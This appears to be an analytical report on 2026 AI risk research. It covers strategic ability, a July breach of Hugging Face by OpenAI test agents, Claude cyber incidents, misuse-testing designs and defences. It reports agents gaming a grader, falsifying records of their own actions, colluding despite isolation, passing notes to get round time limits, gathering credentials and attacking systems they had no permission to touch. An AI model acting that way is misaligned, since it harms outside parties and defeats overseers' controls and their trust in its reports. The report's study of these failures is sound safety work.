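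### Is strategic ability the capability to watch?

*Not all capabilities will be created equal* takes almost the opposite view to Greenblatt's. It argues that AI won't threaten humanity's survival until it can match people at real-world strategy, and that the danger will probably follow soon after. The milestone to watch for is therefore "strategically superhuman" AI, an AI agent better than the best groups of people at getting its way. Such an agent would need to understand individuals and organisations accurately, be skilled at persuading, delegating and forming alliances, and be able to plan and gather resources over years. Outstanding generals, statesmen and chief executives have these skills.

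On this view, the usual milestones can understate or overstate how dangerous an AI is. An AI that is very bad at many human jobs might still be dangerous, because it could get people to do those jobs. It's also possible for an AI to advance quickly in AI research and remain fairly safe, because it has rarely dealt with people who could react to it. The essay's author thinks a very fast research programme would probably still produce good strategists, but this second possibility is the reverse of what Greenblatt fears.

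One commenter pointed out that a brilliant strategist running on a laptop with no money isn't a threat to humanity. The author agreed, since the definition counts only strategic ability that the AI has the resources to use. Another commenter said AI agents might never overtake people at strategy, because people will use AI to improve their own. The author thought this was possible but wasn't very hopeful, because a misaligned AI could usually use the same tools. Barak and Edelman describe a similar contest between an AI strategist and people with AI tools, but they expect people to remain competitive.

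Watching for strategic ability seems useful for spotting an AI that would deliberately take power from people who are trying to keep it. It would give no warning of a slopularity, in which people hand over control themselves. And if Greenblatt is right that industrial strength can replace political skill, people could permanently lose control to an AI that still fails every test of that skill.

### The breach of Hugging Face

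In July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other organisations, without any person telling them to. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software, with some of its usual safeguards switched off. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart began to exchange messages, and about 700 of them then took part in the attack.

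The technical work was very good. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents found previously unknown flaws and took control of several groups of Hugging Face's servers. Much of this was trial and error. Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. The agents could usually tell whether an action had worked, so the failures did little to hold them back.

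Their strategy was much worse. Many agents had tasks that were probably impossible, so they looked for ways to cheat. Within hours, they had found answers that would have earned them full marks. But they had read a published paper about the test and concluded that the grader would also check how they got their answers. OpenAI's grader didn't check this. The agents spent days attacking other systems, largely to learn how to fool the check they expected, and OpenAI says they gained "no improvement on evaluation score".

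The mistake was understandable. The paper described such a check, and an agent stopped running once it had submitted its answer, so it couldn't look at its score and tell the others. Some agents gave up their own chances of passing to gather information about the grader, though they learned little. But hundreds of agents based their plans on a belief that none of them had confirmed. The same thing happened on a smaller scale in the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied.

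Many of the agents also had no clear idea how breaking into Hugging Face would help. Wijk and colleagues used an AI to classify the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. It labeled 97 as interested in the grader, 66 as wanting shared access or credentials, and 44 as partly just exploring. Agents could have several motives, and the investigators didn't have time to check the results carefully.

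The agents were better at organising themselves. One handed out hundreds of assignments, and some of the recipients delegated parts of their work to others. An agent whose time was running out left its notes to another that had the same task and a larger budget. The agents had rules for reserving a piece of work and for vetoing a risky step, although one gave the others only about 40 seconds to object before going ahead. Delegation is one of the skills that *Not all capabilities will be created equal* says to watch for. But about 95% of these agents were copies of a single model, and most were eager to help one another, so this doesn't show that they could lead people who have their own interests.

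Poor judgment kept the agents from getting anything they wanted, but they still breached Hugging Face. A person with the same access could have done much more with it. The agents were mostly looking for information about a test, whereas a spy or an extortionist would have looked for the company's most valuable secrets. The breach therefore better illustrates what AI could do for a malicious operator than what it could achieve for itself.

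### Were the agents seeking power?

OpenAI found that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and started collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group. This resembles, on a small scale, what Carlsmith fears, which is an AI that seeks power because power helps with almost any goal. But as far as anyone has found, the goal was still to pass the test. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Every destructive command it gave to the company's cloud systems was run only as a simulation.

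The agents also paid little attention to people. They falsified some records of their own actions to fool the automated grader, but Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs that they tried to deceive people. One agent considered writing to a real researcher to ask for data, but it first asked the other agents for permission and dropped the idea when one objected that this would be manipulation. An AI planning to take power would presumably have worried much more about who might be watching.

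No agent is known to have warned a person, which is less reassuring. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some had ethical doubts, but the investigators found at most six that considered reporting it. The agents' cooperation is also some evidence against Barak's idea of bounded misalignment, which implies that AIs with different tasks won't cooperate against their instructions. Many of these agents did, and some sacrificed their own scores for the group. But they stayed close to the kind of task they had been given, which fits the other part of Barak's idea.

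Nobody knows what the agents would have done with more time. Most of those involved stopped abruptly on July 12, apparently because something outside their control shut them down. OpenAI says agents turned back to its own network the following week and gained full control of a group of research computers before its security team stepped in. Wijk and colleagues looked mainly at the days up to July 13, and their agreement with OpenAI didn't cover whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances. They also had to rely on AI to read most of the records and complained about its poor judgment.

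### Smaller incidents with Claude

Claude has caused smaller incidents of the same general kind. Anthropic assessed several cybersecurity incidents and found that its models had misbehaved while still trying to solve the exercises they had been given. Each incident involved a single copy of Claude, which didn't hide what it had done and in some cases tried to stop. When Anthropic altered the record of one incident to make it clearer that the target was real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, even though it acknowledged that real harm was more likely.

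Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack. In these exercises, people gave Claude that aim, and Claude went wrong in how it pursued it.

It takes judgment to work out whether a target is real when the evidence is mixed, and to decide whether to carry on when in doubt. A careful person who suspected that a training exercise had spilled into the real world would stop and ask.

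With better judgment, Claude might have stopped sooner, and the agents in OpenAI's test might have given up on impossible tasks. Poor judgment seems to have put outsiders at risk rather than protected them. But none of the models appears to have been trying to take power, so these incidents don't show how well an AI would do if it tried.

An AI with long-term plans and good judgment would have foreseen OpenAI's response to the July breach and left Hugging Face alone. OpenAI locked away the model that had done most of the damage, delayed some of its training and tightened its security. It is also restricting its models' internet access and spending more on monitoring their reasoning.

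## How should misuse be tested for and limited if a person will fill the gap?

The agents that breached Hugging Face gained almost nothing for themselves, but a spy could have gained a lot with their help. Tests of an AI working alone can therefore understate the risk of misuse. In the hypothetical operation with 40 technical steps and 5 judgment calls, the AI succeeds about 2% of the time alone and about 40% of the time with a competent operator. A developer who tested the AI only on its own might release it with few safeguards.

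A failed test also doesn't show how close the AI came to succeeding. An agent that lacks the skill for an operation gets the same score as one that does 39 steps well and then spends six hours on the wrong machine, even though one sentence from a person might have corrected the second agent's mistake. Testers can tell these cases apart by stepping in where a run goes wrong, as Hu and colleagues did with office tasks, and recording how much help the agent needs.

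### Three test designs

| Design | Question it answers | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | What can the AI do without help? | What a competent operator would add |
| Novices with AI against novices without | How many new people could cause harm? | What skilled people gain |
| Experts with AI | How much could the most capable users do? | How few such people want to cause harm |

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) often tests AI alone, on simulated networks called cyber ranges. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares a Chinese model that anyone can download with one of Anthropic's strongest models from June. They did about equally well on three new ranges, though neither completed the hardest one. AISI also estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. For this estimate, AISI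 limited how much text the model could process, which it says understates what models can do. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of task models can complete at this success rate was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its November 2025 estimate of 8 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

These tests already include a little human judgment, because the testers choose the target and define success. That makes them a reasonable guide to automated attacks like exploit_agent's, where the operator also chose the goal beforehand, but a worse guide to operations in which a person keeps making decisions.

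AISI commissioned a test of the second kind from the research organisation RAND. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, gave 157 people hacking challenges and let half of them use AI. On the easiest of three simulated attacks, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for people with technical backgrounds. Hardly anyone finished the harder attacks, with or without AI, and most of the differences could have been due to chance. Novices gained most on the first few questions, which may have encouraged them to continue. The researchers set the goals, so the trial measured how far AI makes up for missing technical skill, not whether novices could plan a crime.

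How much AI helps people in a trial depends heavily on what they have to do. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares earlier trials, including one in which AI made 57 novices about four times as accurate on biology tasks at a computer. The laboratory trial with 153 novices found no significant benefit on its main measure.

The trial in which biologists planned a difficult laboratory procedure with Claude Mythos Preview is an example of the third design, although not all of them were specialists in the procedure. *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's safety tests, reports that they made an average of 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for people using the older Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for people using the even older Opus 4.5. Since people did worse with Opus 4.6 than with Opus 4.5, a difference of about one error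 may mean little.

The same summary shows that testing AI alone can also exaggerate the danger. Mythos Preview scored 57% on a set of virology questions, compared with 22% for experts. Yet people working with its help still wrote plans with several fatal mistakes.

People can even make an AI's results worse. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) studied a 24-hour university hacking contest with 17 new puzzles. The best agent working alone scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough for second place among the human teams, at a cost of about $96. People who used an AI assistant often held it back by giving it poor instructions or too little background. Weaker players sometimes just repeated a question, hoping for a better answer.

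Contest puzzles have a checkable answer, and the organisers choose the targets, so good human judgment could add little. Even so, Tang and colleagues found that some puzzles were hard for agents but manageable for people. They suggest letting the agent work alone most of the time while a person occasionally steers and checks it. A test that forces people to do more than that could underestimate what a sensible attacker could do.

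A developer therefore needs all three designs and should base its safeguards on the worst plausible result. Tests with experts matter most if the concern is a state or a well-funded group, but they are the hardest to run well. Experts are scarce and expensive, and a test with only a dozen biologists is too small to support firm conclusions.

### The PPOu framework

Testing what an AI system can do doesn't show how likely people are to misuse it. In *The PPOu Framework*, Goldstein and Sastry (2024) divide that question into three stages. *Plausibility* is whether people could use a system for a particular harmful purpose. *Performance* is how well it would serve that purpose compared with other tools. *Observed use* is whether people do use it that way. Human judgment affects the answer at every stage.

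Before the first stage, somebody has to think of the harmful purpose. Goldstein and Sastry acknowledge that their framework can't reduce uncertainty about misuses that nobody has thought of. An attacker with unusual aims may be the first to think of one.

At the plausibility stage, testers act as attackers, so they supply the strategy themselves. A single success shows that the misuse is possible, but a failure is harder to interpret because the model may have the ability even if the testers didn't know how to bring it out.

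The performance stage requires a baseline. For hacking, Goldstein and Sastry suggest comparing the AI with existing software, a person using that software, and a large team of people and machines. The choice of baseline can change the result, since an AI that greatly increases what one person can do may add very little to a large team.

In one experiment, people devised the scheme and AI did the writing. Researchers sent 7,132 American state legislators letters, some written by people and some by AI, to see whether someone could use AI to fake public opinion. The legislators answered the AI's letters only slightly less often than those written by people. But researchers can't ethically give real propagandists an AI and watch what they do with it, so they have to guess how good an attacker's judgment would be.

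Goldstein and Sastry recommend recording what people have used an AI for, who they were, and how often it happened. In their example, developers worry that terrorists will ask an AI to design a chemical weapon, but the terrorists ask for help with the timing and logistics of an attack. They already had a weapon in mind and wanted help with some of the judgment. Safeguards that covered only chemistry would not have blocked these requests.

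Goldstein and Sastry say they mainly discuss people using AI rather than AI agents acting automatically. Most cases in 2026 fall between the two. Evaluators could adapt the framework by listing the decisions they expect the operator to make in each misuse, then testing the AI with someone who can make those decisions.

### When each request looks harmless

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, points out that a model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether it is for marketing or fraud. The harm depends on how the sender combines the email with other harmless-looking work. In 2025, spies exploited this by splitting up their requests.

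Boaz Barak sees the same difficulty when governments abuse their power. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, he notes that a human employee can go home, talk to a neighbour and read the news, while an AI in a secret facility sees little beyond its task. It may not know that the task is part of an illegal seizure of power.

Refusals tend to stop people who explain too much, along with some who have done nothing wrong. In the RAND trial, where everyone was part of an authorised exercise, half of the people with AI had requests refused. Of those, 40% had to follow up at least three times, which slowed them down.

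A company can look for misuse across many requests, which a model answering one of them can't do. Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, and each of the attacker's requests is 1.3 times as common among attackers as among honest users. One such request is very weak evidence. But if the requests are independent, the chance that the account belongs to an attacker is about 2% after 20 requests and 78% after 40. If the attacker spreads the 40 requests evenly over four accounts, the chance for each account is only about 0.14%, unless the company links the accounts.

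These numbers are invented, and they overstate how well the company could detect misuse. An honest security tester makes many of the same requests as an attacker, in the same order, so each request adds less evidence than the one before. Even at 78%, more than one in five of the accounts the company closed would belong to innocent people. The company would do better to use such a score to decide which accounts a person should examine.

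Attackers can also divide their work among several companies' models. Aguirre and colleagues recommend that AI companies and security teams build a widely accessible database linking misuse of AI to actual attacks. The database would help a company recognise an operation even if it had seen only part of it.

Monitoring for misuse means reading a lot of private conversations. Goldstein and Sastry suggest that companies could monitor some users more closely than others, such as those who haven't verified their identity. Barak proposes AI monitors for government secrets, partly because people can erase an AI's memory after it has read them. Erasing the AI's memory might also make monitoring less intrusive for ordinary users, if they trusted the company to do it. But companies can't monitor a model that an attacker runs on their own machines.

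### Removing technical skill

A developer could instead remove from the model the technical skills that the operator lacks. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026.

Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot unintentionally made its model better at hacking as it trained the model more, partly through security material in the general training data and partly through security tasks in reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks. It then tested two versions of the model on recently disclosed software flaws, allowing three attempts at each. The version trained on everything solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%.

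This comparison is useful because few developers publish one. It also shows that the removal achieved little. The previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Without the removal, the score would have risen by 57 points, and the removal reduced that gain by about a sixth. An attacker who didn't care which victims they hit could make up for the loss by attacking about 12% more targets.

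Such an attacker could also use another model. In Moonshot's test, a rival open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7%, so the removal protects people only if other developers do something similar. The test was Moonshot's own, but AISI found that the released model matched Mythos 5 on three ranges, which confirms that a good deal of skill remained.

Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid releasing an open model that advanced the limits of what AI can do in hacking, a more modest goal than making the model harmless. It says K3.1 Pro is still worse at hacking than closed models released three or more months earlier. It also thinks open models are useful to people who check old software for flaws, since such software seldom gets a security review. Removing much more of the model's hacking skill would probably make it worse at that work, and perhaps at programming generally.

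### Restricting access

If users supply the judgment, it makes sense to check who they are, since a company may learn more about someone's intentions from where they work than from what they request. Anthropic does this with Mythos, the version of its model with fewer safeguards. IntuitionLabs quotes the company as limiting Mythos 5.1 to "a small set of vetted organizations". Fable 5.1, the version for everyone else, blocks certain cybersecurity and biology tasks, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September models.

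This protection is short-lived. In July, AISI estimated that the best open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% that month in a British and American government test in which leading US models averaged 76.2%. By November, about five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5, anyone could download K3.1 Pro. Nobody can withdraw an open model once it is released, and users can remove its safeguards. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* quotes AISI as warning of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

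Five months can still be valuable. If a company gives defenders a strong model first, they can find and repair flaws before attackers have anything as good. Barak similarly sees refusals in biology as a way to gain time for better defences. If defenders don't use the time, the restriction just postpones the attacks.

### Making targets harder to attack

Narayanan and Kapoor think the main defences against misuse have to be outside the model. Against email fraud, they prefer filters that catch suspicious messages, browsers that block dangerous sites, and training for recipients. Against biological weapons, they would concentrate on the stages where someone has to obtain materials. These defences work whether a person or an AI made the plan, even if the model's developer is careless or the attacker uses an open model.

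Narayanan and Kapoor accept that refusals can discourage casual attackers. But they worry that restricting models will mostly hurt defenders, because determined attackers can train their own.

Barak goes further and argues that AI will probably help defenders of computer systems more than attackers. He thinks companies neglect security because programmers' time is expensive and new features bring in money. The computer scientist Donald Knuth stopped adding features to TeX, his typesetting program, around 1990 and has only fixed bugs since, so few remain. If programming becomes almost free, other developers can have both features and security, and AI may eventually help them prove mathematically that important programs are secure. Hospitals and city halls that can't afford security staff could have AI agents install fixes and watch their networks day and night.

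Some evidence from 2026 supports Barak. The UK government tested leading models on its own software, and Digital Watch's *UK evaluates frontier AI for operational cybersecurity applications* reports that departments fixed all the critical flaws the models found. Human experts checked the findings and decided which mattered most. The government's account, *When AI leaves the lab*, says the best results came from giving models narrow jobs within a structured process. Like attackers, defenders can supply the judgment and leave the technical work to AI, and they know their own systems better than an outsider does.

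But government departments have experts, and many of the victims in 2026 were ordinary companies that had been slow to install fixes. Suppose a shop takes 14 days to install a fix, and attackers need 10 days to work out from the fix how to attack the old version. The shop is vulnerable for 4 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the shop is vulnerable for 13 days. If the shop then gets an AI agent that installs fixes within a day, the danger from published fixes disappears. Barak's prediction may well be right about this last step, but exploit_agent and the October campaign show what happens before companies reach it.

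Barak thinks attackers may adopt AI sooner than defenders, and wants companies and governments to help small organisations catch up. He is less sure that defenders have the advantage in biology, where he recommends screening DNA orders, detecting outbreaks early and developing vaccines faster. These measures depend on people and equipment as well as software.

### Measures that work better against misalignment

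A measure that barely affects a criminal may be a serious obstacle to an AI acting alone. The hypothetical operation shows the difference.

| Change to the AI | Operator and AI succeed | AI alone succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 40% | about 2% |
| Technical accuracy falls from 99% to 97% | about 17% | about 1% |
| Accuracy on judgment calls falls from 50% to 30% | about 40% | about 0.2% |

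Reducing the AI's technical skill lowers the chance of success by the same proportion whether the AI works alone or with a human operator. Reducing its judgment doesn't affect an operator who makes all the judgment calls, but it makes the AI alone about 13 times less likely to succeed. A cautious developer could therefore decide not to train its models in simulated businesses, negotiations and conflicts, which Greenblatt suggests as a way to teach strategy. This would also deny strategic advice to criminals who plan badly. But honest customers want good strategic advice too, and a competitor may sell it to them.

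Limits on how long an AI can work unsupervised have a similar effect. If a person must approve the AI's work every hour, that person may stop a misaligned AI from carrying out its plan, but a criminal using the AI will approve the work. Giving the approvals would still take the criminal time. At 23 hours each, the roughly 100 successful break-ins of the October campaign would have needed about 2,300 approvals, or 38 hours of work at one minute per approval. But someone who runs an open model can remove the requirement.

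Time limits also have to cover anything one agent can pass to another. In July, OpenAI's agents got around their time limits by leaving notes for other agents that had more time.

Monitoring for misalignment may be easier than monitoring for misuse, because the developer can often see everything the AI does. Barak argues that if current models don't secretly pursue aims of their own, one can safely monitor another, even if the monitor is the stronger model. That depends on the two not cooperating against people, and the July agents were very willing to cooperate with one another.

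Narayanan and Kapoor would rely mostly on the same defences against misaligned AI as against misuse, since a well-protected computer is hard to break into in either case. They also expect organisations to trust an AI with important decisions only after it has behaved well in less important ones. That caution is sensible for a company choosing what to automate, but it wouldn't have protected Hugging Face, which had never given OpenAI's agents permission to do anything on its servers.
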